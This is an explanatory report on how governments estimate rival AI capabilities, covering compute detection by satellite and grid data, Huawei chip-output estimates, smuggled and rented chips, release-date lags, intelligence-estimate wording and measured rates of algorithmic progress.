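# How governments misjudge rival AI: visible computing power, hidden algorithmic progress and errors in intelligence estimates

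## What outsiders can and cannot see of a rival's AI work

Governments that compete in artificial intelligence (AI) try to estimate how capable their rivals' systems are. Officials use these estimates to decide how much to spend, which exports to block and how much time they have to test a system for safety. Part of the evidence is physical, because developers train and run AI models on large numbers of specialised chips, housed in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. The resulting computing power, called compute, depends on the number and quality of the chips and on how long they run. The rest of the evidence is knowledge inside companies, including training methods, experimental results and the abilities of models that nobody outside has used. Better methods and data let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, and this improvement, called algorithmic progress,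 does not show up in satellite images.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that nobody can count AI as they could count planes or missiles in older arms races, and that two governments may well disagree about which of them is stronger. Secrecy makes this worse. According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), neither the two governments nor their companies have a reason to disclose progress or constraints, and the true state of the competition rarely becomes clear until some event exposes it. The bank's example is the January 2025 release of R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which revealed a much narrower gap than many Americans had expected.

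Most of the public evidence is about American estimates of Chinese AI. Much less is known about how Beijing judges American AI, and even less about other governments' estimates of their rivals.

### From chips to a released model

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, can serve as an example at each stage, starting with chips. Outsiders can trace chips through manufacturers' sales and export licences, and Washington restricts what Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, may sell to China. The official figures leave out smuggled chips, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that extensive smuggling networks have brought restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. The figures also don't show who used which chips. Fortune (2026) reported that Moonshot has not disclosed the hardware behind K3, although the company is a partner of Huawei,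 which makes Chinese AI chips. Even an analyst with a good figure for all the chips in China would not know how many were used for K3.

A large data centre for AI chips is hard to hide because it uses so much power. Running 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips takes about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A determined government might still generate that much in secret, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce a similar amount.

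Smaller AI sites are hard to distinguish from the many other facilities that use similar amounts of power. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) uses a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide (a 70% confidence interval) and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Pilz and Heim thought the first range was probably too low, partly because Chinese facilities were missing from it. A cluster equivalent to 1,000 H100s draws about one megawatt, as do many hospitals, hotels and cold stores.

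Analysts therefore combine methods, looking for suspect buildings in satellite and infrared images, unexplained demand on the power grid, and traces of construction in suppliers' documents and social media posts. Sensors that detect the vibration of cooling compressors can confirm a site but are little use for finding one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) acknowledges that a data centre under water, or one with very tight security, could evade much of this detection.

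Even a perfect photograph of a data center would not show what the chips inside are doing. They might be training a new model, answering customers' questions or running hundreds of small experiments. Intelligence services can search network traffic for the patterns of a large training run. But IFP, an American think tank, reported in August 2026 that American companies disclose almost nothing about how they divide their compute among these uses.

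Outsiders see least of the training stage. A developer chooses a design for the model, assembles data and tries out many variants, most of which outsiders never hear about. Developers used to publish some of this. IFP notes that OpenAI described the design, training recipe and data of its GPT-3 model in detail in 2020, and that Google published scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute, data and design to capability, in 2022. They now disclose very little. One of the main drivers of recent progress is a form of training that rewards a model for answers a program can check, but outsiders still have a poor understanding of how much it contributes.

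Outsiders can still see indirect evidence in research papers, job advertisements and press coverage. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* points out that Chinese media had run glowing profiles of DeepSeek since 2023, with details down to the floor area of an office, and that its home city of Hangzhou offered AI developers up to about $34 million a year in computing subsidies. Such signs show that a company is worth watching, but not how good its next model will be.

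In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Beijing calls such charges groundless. If Anthropic is right, some of K3's strength came from American models, and an outsider could not work out how much from a chip count or the finished product.

Once a model is trained, only its developer uses it for weeks or months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues). Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Acharya and Delaney) describes an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard in the leading mathematics competition and was still months from release when the weaker GPT-5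 came out. A government may not have a clear view even of the models its own country's developers are using internally because, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) observes, AI regulations focus on systems available to outside users.

The wait between finishing a model and releasing it distorts comparisons. Suppose an American developer finishes a model in January and releases it in June, while a Chinese developer finishes an equally good one in July and releases it in August. The Chinese company appears two months behind by release date, but the true capability lag, the time between one side reaching a level and the other matching it, is six months. In general, the lag between releases equals the true lag plus the follower's waiting period minus the leader's (here 6 + 1 − 5 = 2). An American official who relied on release dates would overrate the Chinese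 company, and a Chinese official would underrate the American one.

### Each side is opaque in its own way

Outsiders can test a model once it is released, but how much they can test depends on the form of the release. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they hold much of what the model has learned. American labs generally keep the weights of their best models on private servers and let users talk to the model through an app, according to Scientific American. When a lab publishes the weights, anyone with the hardware can run the model. Most Chinese labs do publish them, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* (Lv, 2026) reported that on a single day in August 2026, DeepSeek launched the official version of V4 Pro and Alibaba released the weights of a Qwen3.8 model.

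American testers can examine a leading Chinese model on their own machines for as long as they like. But they cannot determine from the model what data and hardware its developers used or which attempts failed, and they learn nothing about its unreleased successor.

Chinese analysts, by contrast, have no official access to Anthropic's models in China, and the company shared Mythos Preview only with selected partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*. JPMorganChase reports that some in China now call Mythos a "reverse DeepSeek".

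Espionage may make up for part of this. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney expects China to follow American work closely, because security at American AI projects will probably be too weak to prevent it. Delaney thinks Beijing could still be unprepared if there is a sudden algorithmic breakthrough, or if influential people in China keep believing that the current type of model will never lead to superintelligence. In the second case, the government could have accurate reports and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

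It is unclear how long Chinese labs will keep releasing their models openly. By April 2026 some had begun to withhold the weights of their latest models, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. In August, however, Webster (2026) wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* that open releases had continued. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, see Beijing moving towards a tiered system in which basic models would be released freely, frontier models (the most capable of their time) would undergo security review, and the most sensitive models would be restricted to domestic use.

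In October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. Foreigners could still use Chinese models online, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). DeepSeek's policy of 3 December requires separate approvals for online service and for open weights, ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reported. If this separation between online access and open weights takes hold, foreign analysts will be unable to download the models they most want to examine, and the best Chinese model they can run themselves will no longer be a good guide to the best one in China.

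### What an intelligence estimate is

Analysts estimate when they cannot know. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964), a senior American intelligence official, illustrates this with an officer who briefs colleagues on aerial photographs. The officer first points out a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which is close to plain fact. The officer then judges that the field is "almost certainly" military, given the aircraft and shelters on it. Finally, the officer says the other country will probably lengthen the runway, but there is hardly any evidence for this, since that country may not have decided yet. Kent warned that the things one most wants to know about a rival are usually the ones it guards best.

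The existence of a rival's data centre and the size of its power supply are facts. The claim that it trains frontier models is a judgment, and the claim that its owner will use it to overtake the United States is closer to a guess.

The most formal American intelligence assessment is the National Intelligence Estimate, which gives the agencies' joint view of a foreign development. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* explains that these estimates do not directly compare American and foreign capabilities. This is an awkward gap for AI, because judging how far one country lags behind another requires good information about both.

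ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, tells analysts how to express doubt. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015) defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80% and "very likely" as 80 to 95%. It also requires analysts to separate information from assumptions, and to state an assumption openly when it fills an important gap in the information. In 1951, before these definitions existed, an estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but the colleagues who approved the wording had understood it to mean anything from 20 to 80%.

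An estimate of a rival's AI can be wrong about its present level, its speed of progress or the rival's intentions, and public statements often mix the three. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, the US threat assessment of March 2026 called China the most capable competitor in AI, a claim about level, and added that it aims to displace the United States as leader by 2030, a claim about intentions. Rendall and colleagues read those intentions differently, and argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reported a claim about speed by Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, who said in June 2026 that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year.

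A rival's rate of progress is harder to estimate than its current level because estimating the rate takes two measurements, and their errors can add up. If analysts can misjudge the rival's lag by three months each time they measure it, they can misjudge the change between two measurements by six months. An error that large can make a rival that is falling behind seem to be catching up.

### Error and bias

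An overestimate puts the rival's capability above its true level at a given date, and an underestimate puts it below. Bias is error that leans in one direction across many estimates. In the invented figures below, two offices each make six estimates of how many months a rival trails, and the true answer is always eight. A positive error means that the office overestimated the rival by placing it closer than it was.

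| | Estimated lag (months) | Error (true lag minus estimate) | Average size of error | Bias (average error, sign included) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 2, 14, 3, 13, 5, 11 | +6, −6, +5, −5, +3, −3 | 4.7 | 0 |
| Office B | 10, 11, 9, 10, 11, 9 | −2, −3, −1, −2, −3, −1 | 2 | −2 |

Office A is badly wrong every time but has no bias. Office B is more accurate on every measure except the last, because it underestimates the rival all six times. If each estimate were equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others, all six would err in the same direction about 3% of the time. Analysts read the same reports and one another's work, so real estimates are rarely independent, and a run of similar errors may be a single mistake repeated.

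R1 showed that many Americans had underestimated DeepSeek, but one case cannot show whether an office is like B or is like A and made an unusually bad estimate. It is also unclear who made the error. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that keen analysts had been following the company while the wider American debate missed it. What US intelligence knew is classified, though some Pentagon employees had reportedly tried DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024.

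### Two opposed hypotheses

One hypothesis is that analysts underestimate rivals with few chips and good methods because they have decent figures for chips but poor ones for methods, and so judge overall capability by chips. JPMorganChase interprets the R1 episode this way, and adds that a belief in some American circles that China could only imitate had created a false sense of security. Brookings' *Competing AI Strategies for the US and China* describes how Chinese companies have had to make up for scarce compute with algorithmic and engineering solutions. The shortage may therefore push developers towards the kind of progress that outsiders cannot measure.

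The opposite hypothesis is that analysts assume the worst about what they cannot see, and so overestimate the rival. No one can rule out a secret model or an unpublished breakthrough, and an official who misses a real threat may expect more blame than one who raises a false alarm. American estimates of Soviet weapons are the precedent usually cited.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rival has a tenth of the home side's compute, but its methods get three times as much out of each chip. Its effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, is then three tenths of the home side's. Analysts who count only chips will report one tenth, while those who assume a secret tenfold advantage in methods will report parity. Both groups have the chip count right, but the first underestimates the rival's effective compute by a factor of three and the second overestimates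 it by about the same factor.

If the first hypothesis holds, new releases should keep exceeding earlier estimates, especially releases from developers short of chips. If the second holds, estimates should exceed what later emerges, especially where outsiders can see least. Both may be true of different people, or of the same agency before and after a shock like R1. The direction of the error under the first hypothesis also depends on the rival. Chinese analysts who judged American AI by its chips alone would overestimate it if American developers used their compute wastefully, but a model like Mythos could still surprise them if its strength came from methods they had not seen.

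## Estimates of a rival's computing power

The claim that analysts underestimate rivals because they judge them by their chips assumes that analysts count the chips well. They usually can for a single large building, but counts for a whole country are much rougher. In 2025, the US Commerce Department's estimate of how many AI chips Huawei could make that year was about a quarter of the number Huawei went on to ship.

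### From cooling equipment to chips

Epoch AI, a research group that publishes a database of AI data centres, has the most detailed public method. Its *Methodology* describes how staff find sites through news reports, company announcements and social media, then buy satellite images of them. They look for cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation nearby. A warehouse or factory may have one of these but rarely has them all. Permits are also a useful source in the United States, where a developer normally needs an air-quality permit because diesel generators pollute. The application may give the number and capacity of the generators.

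The chips turn their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power they use. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its floor area and the number and size of its fans, then multiplies by the number of units. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit document. Epoch AI then allows for heat from other equipment to estimate the power available to the computers, and divides this by the power needed for each chip and its share of the server to estimate the number of chips. This requires knowing the type of chip, which Epoch AI infers, if nobody has disclosed it, from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. It states the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed.

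Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That range may be too narrow for China, because the group tested its cooling model partly on cases it had used to tune it, and its database is mostly American. Misidentifying equipment can also produce much larger errors. Staff initially mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, so the model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size.

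A Chinese example is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* infers that the first building was running by June 2025 from the coloured streaks that moving fans left on a satellite image. Cars parked outside another building helped date its opening to May 2026. By August three buildings were running, with an estimated 170 megawatts of power for computers and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Satellite images could not show how full the racks were, so Epoch AI used a reported occupancy rate for the area of about 76%.

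Huawei's chips need more power than Nvidia's for the same amount of computing. An analyst who correctly measured Horinger's power at 170 megawatts but assumed it used Nvidia chips would conclude that it could run well over 100,000 H100s, and so would overestimate its computing power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger at only 7% of the capacity of the largest site in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

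Sites that nobody has looked at are a bigger problem. The database began with 13 American data centres, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%, so the share it misses is quite uncertain. Many sites below 100 megawatts go unnoticed, and together they could hold a lot of compute.

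An older dataset has the same weakness. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public data on about 500 systems and found 75% of their total performance in the United States and 15% in China. They estimate that their data cover only 10 to 20% of the world total but believe the shares are broadly representative. This holds only if Chinese owners disclose as much as American ones. If the dataset covered half as large a fraction of China's computing power as of America's, the American advantage would be 2.5 to 1 instead of 5 to 1.

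Chinese official totals are only a limited check. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports 788 EFLOPS for June 2025 (one EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second), equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. Yet according to Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), the official target for 2025 was 105 EFLOPS. The same report adds up projected capacity and gets more than 750. These figures almost certainly measure different things. The choice of numerical precision alone can double a total, since an H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit ones.

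Chinese analysts probably have an easier job counting American compute. Many American permits are online, Nvidia publishes its sales, and Epoch AI has already done much of the counting. The accuracy of the Chinese estimates is not public.

### Huawei's output in 2025

Satellite images show roughly how many chips a company has installed. To estimate how many more it will get, analysts start from the factories. They multiply the number of silicon wafers a plant can process each month by the share that goes to AI chips, the number of dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) on each wafer, and the yield, the share of dies that work. Then they check the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the dies in a finished chip. Whichever runs out first, working dies or memory, limits output.

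Yield is especially hard to estimate from outside. If a plant's yield rises from 30% to 40%, it makes a third more good dies but looks the same from above.

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, McGuire cited sources familiar with Huawei's plans who put the figure at 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire's own calculations used 400,000 as the middle case and 800,000, double what McGuire took to be the highest public estimate, as a deliberately aggressive one.

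In fact, a higher estimate was already public. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) had put output at 805,000 three months earlier. McGuire's article attributes a much lower figure for 2025, 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, to their firm, SemiAnalysis. The September analysis gives a similar range, 250,000 to 300,000, but as a forecast for 2026.

The market research firm IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in China in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. McGuire's aggressive case was almost exactly right. The Commerce Department's estimate was too low by a factor of four, if it was counting the same thing.

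Kessler's estimate and IDC's count may not have measured the same thing. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes Kessler as speaking of "production capacity", while IDC counted shipments. The difference matters because Huawei had a large stock of foreign parts. In 2023 and 2024 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies that reached Huawei in breach of export controls. Most of Huawei's 2025 output was the Ascend 910C, which uses two dies, and the breakdown by Patel and colleagues implies that the year's chips needed about 1.5 million dies. The TSMC dies left after Huawei's 2024 production could have supplied all of them. An estimate of what Chinese factories could make on their own might therefore have been fairly accurate but still a poor guide to how many chips Chinese companies would receive. However, Kessler also projected that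 most or all of the 200,000 would go to companies in China, which suggests that the department did mean it as a figure for supply.

Memory was the other large unknown. The United States announced controls on advanced memory on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. According to Patel and colleagues, South Korea's Samsung sent China seven million stacks of it between those dates. China's total stock of 13 million stacks was enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips. They calculated that Huawei would have made 1,175,000 Ascend chips in 2025 if memory had not limited production. For 2026 they forecast about 300,000 chips if Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory, and more than five million if memory were no constraint. Forecasts of Huawei's output therefore depended largely on estimates of how much memory China could make or smuggle.

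McGuire's main conclusion holds under all these estimates of Huawei's output, which differ by a factor of four but leave Nvidia at least twenty times ahead. McGuire multiplies the number of each type of chip by its total processing performance, a measure of calculating speed used in American export rules, and adds up the results. Nvidia made about 4.5 million chips in 2025. If Huawei made 800,000, that would be 18% of Nvidia's total by number but only about 5% by processing performance, because the average Nvidia chip was roughly three and a half times as powerful. With 400,000 chips, Huawei's processing performance would be less than 3% of Nvidia's, and with 200,000 it would be a little over 1%.

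On McGuire's figures, including other manufacturers would lower the 5% to about 4%, because Google's chips would add about 34% to Nvidia's total, while those of Cambricon, a Chinese designer, would add only about 12% to Huawei's. Advertised speed also overstates how well Huawei's chips perform. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed only 60% as well as an H100, although its advertised processing performance is about 80% of the H100's. Epoch AI extends the comparison to 2028 and finds that Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output even if it smuggled ten times as much usable memory as China could supply.

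But the ratio describes Huawei's position as a manufacturer and is a poor measure of how much compute Chinese developers have. Nvidia itself shipped about 2.2 million cards in China in the same year, by IDC's count. Huawei's position did matter for export policy. The House Select Committee on China (2025) noted press reports that estimates of Huawei's capacity influenced the decision to sell Nvidia's H200 to China.

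### Smuggled chips and rented clusters

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count all the chips that Chinese companies can use, including those in other countries. It estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about a seventh of the world total, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | High end divided by low end |
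|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 2.0 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 3.0 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 7.0 |

Legal purchases are easier to estimate than smuggling because the sellers are public companies and report their revenue. There is very little data on smuggling. The think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, but its 90% range ran from 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk estimated smuggling in 2025 by running a simulation 200,000 times, each time drawing every uncertain quantity at random from a range of plausible values. The median was initially 240,000 H100-equivalents, but it rose to 312,000 after news broke of an alleged plot by executives of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, to sell $2.6 billion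 worth of Nvidia chips to China.

One criminal case raised the estimate by 30%, and discovering a smuggling ring nearly always raises such an estimate. A count that includes only known cases is therefore likely to be too low. Analysts can add an allowance for what they have not found, as ChinaTalk does for rented compute, but the size of the allowance is a guess. Other errors can make an estimate too high. ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have burned out, and smuggled chips may be hard to run in large clusters because Nvidia will not service them.

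Rented chips are the largest item in the table. Chinese companies use clusters abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. The biggest single uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses with the American company Oracle. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese customers, and none would say. Datasets that sort machines by location, like the one by Pilz and colleagues, count all this compute under other countries. ChinaTalk doubts that it is much use for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. That seems too strong because, as a reader of the article objected, a company can run the whole job inside the foreign cluster, and rules against sending Chinese users' data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

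A second ChinaTalk author started from the compute needed to train and serve China's models and also got roughly 2.8 million. The two compared their work only after they had finished. Their agreement is encouraging, but with ranges this wide it could be partly luck, and the first author would be shocked if the figure were accurate to much better than an order of magnitude.

Any such total still counts training and serving users together. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia and use them to serve users, with no current plans to train on them. Without that report, an analyst who saw the building might well have mistaken it for the training site of DeepSeek's next model. The two activities use power in different patterns, and *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) cites research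 by Kimpson and colleagues that tells them apart using readings from a facility's electricity meter, though an American agency would first need access to the meter.

### Could a rival hide a large data centre?

*How to Catch a GPU* estimates that satellite images can reliably reveal a secret data centre only if it draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre of that size needs large cooling towers or chillers, but its building may cover only 2,000 square metres. This combination is unusual, since only 3% of US commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. An image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. The threshold is based on that one small study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

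These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that if a government did try, outsiders could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger one would be difficult to conceal. The paper uses chip sales to set a rough upper limit on what could be hidden. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, and investigators could probably trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

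A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be bigger than Horinger, but less than a tenth the size of Colossus 2, and would add less than 4% to ChinaTalk's total for China. Secret data centres are therefore a minor source of error in an estimate of national compute, far smaller than smuggling and renting. They are still a serious problem for anyone enforcing a treaty, and could matter if a small cluster were enough for a breakthrough.

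A government could also spread a training run over many small sites. Parshall considers clusters of 16 H100s. Each cluster draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. It runs day and night, while most businesses use much less power after closing time, so a utility could pick it out by comparing its customers' records. A utility in British Columbia faced a similar problem when cannabis growers were stealing electricity at up to 4,000 sites, each using about as much as one of these clusters. It compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its meters recorded, and cut the annual theft by more than 80%.

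Chips are easier to hide at the site of a business that already uses more electricity than they do. Parshall calculates that a very large training run (10²⁷ operations within two years) would need about 20,000 H100s. In one place they would draw 32 megawatts, and only about fifty American industrial sites, such as refineries and steel mills, use enough power to mask that, so inspectors could visit them all. If the chips were split into many small clusters at ordinary businesses, Parshall estimates that inspectors would in many scenarios have to make some 30,000 visits a year, about as many as America's workplace safety agency makes now.

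Estimating computing power this way requires access to the grid's records and to the buildings. A government has that access at home and might get it abroad under a treaty. American analysts watching China today have access to neither the records nor the buildings, and Parshall's figures for buildings and meters are for the United States.

IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies track large foreign stocks of compute, and what the owners use them for, much as they track the material for nuclear weapons. The agencies would do this without waiting for a treaty, using satellite images, human sources, intercepted communications and an accounting of the chip supply chain. IFP also proposes a joint unit for Chinese technology whose analysts would see the raw intelligence from all the agencies.

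ChinaTalk proposes requiring cloud companies to identify their customers to the government. This looks like the better place to start. Rented chips have the widest absolute range in the table, 1.2 million H100-equivalents. More satellite images would do little to narrow that range, but many of the companies that could narrow it are American.

### The size of the error

ChinaTalk's range runs from about a third below its central estimate of China's compute to about 70% above it. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. If China's total compute grew at that rate, an error of this size would equal about six or seven months of growth, and a fourfold error like the one over Huawei's chips a year and a half.

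The estimates are accurate enough to show that the United States is well ahead, since even at the top of the range China would have only about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but not whether the gap narrowed over the past year. The Huawei figure, the only official estimate here that later data can check, was too low. Undiscovered smuggling would make other counts too low as well, while announced projects that never open and chips that fall short of their advertised speed would make them too high.

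## Estimates of a rival's algorithmic progress

Outsiders cannot observe a rival's methods directly, so when a model performs better than its compute can explain, they credit the difference to algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the part of growth that extra labour and capital do not account for.

When analysts attribute to algorithms whatever performance the chip count doesn't explain, errors in that count distort their estimate of algorithmic progress. If they miss a third of the chips behind a Chinese model because smugglers supplied them, they will credit better algorithms with gains that came from the uncounted chips. They can still judge the model's abilities correctly by testing it, but they will be wrong about why it is good, and may conclude that export controls hardly matter.

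### Measuring the pace of the whole field

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on standard collections of text, mostly from Wikipedia. For each model they recorded its loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word), its number of weights N, the amount of training text D and the publication date. They began with a known scaling law:

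loss = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

L₀ is the error that no model can avoid, and a, b, α and β are constants. The second term shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the third as the training text grows. Ho and colleagues then let both terms shrink by a further fixed percentage each year, as if later developers had more weights and text than they really did. Fitting the formula to the 231 models gives the size of this yearly gain. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rates for weights and text add up to a single rate for compute.

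One study estimated that the compute needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold improvement a year (1.8 to 6.3). Growth in compute still improved performance more than better algorithms did. The study covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, in which developers reward the model for correct answers.

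The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at a given date. Ho has since called this assumption clearly false, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. It is the main problem with this line of research for an intelligence analyst, who wants to know how two developers differ at the same date.

The assumption can also distort the average. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Parker Whitfill points out that companies with the largest datasets also tend to have the best algorithms, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. Whitfill's preliminary finding is that the method may overstate the growth rate by a factor of nine. Correcting for that would lower an estimate of 2.7 times a year to about 1.1 times.

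*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) covers more recent models by combining 38 benchmarks into one capability score. It assumes that score = k × log(compute) + b, where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. The researchers estimated k at 0.168 by comparing large and small models within the same Llama family, which Meta had trained with the same methods. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This estimate depends heavily on which Llama family is used. The yearly factor is 5 with the first generation, 4 with the second and 20 with Llama 3.1, and the researchers do not know why.

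The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least training compute any model has needed so far to reach each level of capability. This is a good measure of how quickly a follower can reproduce what the leader did last year, but a poor measure of how fast the leader is advancing. It can also be badly wrong when data are sparse. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 matched Grok 4, another American model, with about a fifth of the compute a month after Grok 4's release, which taken literally would mean progress of 5¹² (244 million) times a year.

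*The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the prices providers charge for running models, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the most recent figure, which pools four earlier estimates.

| Source | Evidence | Improvement per year | Range |
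|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Next-word prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices for running open models | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× (90%) |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Two model families | 3.5× | 2–40× (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 38 benchmarks combined | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level | 16× or 60×, depending on the average used | 2–200× (80%) |
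| Epoch AI | Ho's own judgment, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |
| Tadepalli | Pool of four estimates | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |

Three of these estimates are close to three times a year, but their agreement is weaker support than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists a similar cluster, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. One is for the compute used in training, one is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and one is for the cost of running a finished model. There is no particular reason for these to be equal.

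Governments have received very different estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of two to six a year. It cites a 2024 study, almost certainly the one by Ho and colleagues, which uses data only up to 2023. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a factor of three to 60 a year.

### Gains that depend on scale

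All these rates assume that better methods give every developer the same gain in efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by experiment. The fit by Ho and colleagues implied that pre-training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main inventions of the period and found a combined gain of only 7.9 times. Multiplying the inventions' separate gains would have given 21.7 times, so their effects partly overlap.

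They then trained the two main designs of the period at a range of sizes: the LSTM, which was standard before 2017, and the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. To reach an easy target, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute, and to reach a harder one, about a twenty-ninth. Extrapolated to 2023 compute levels, the transformer's advantage grows to 352 times. A better split of compute between model size and training text, which developers adopted around 2022, adds a factor of 3.7, and all other changes add a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total efficiency gain of about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain comes from the transformer and the better split of compute, and both give larger gains in larger training runs.

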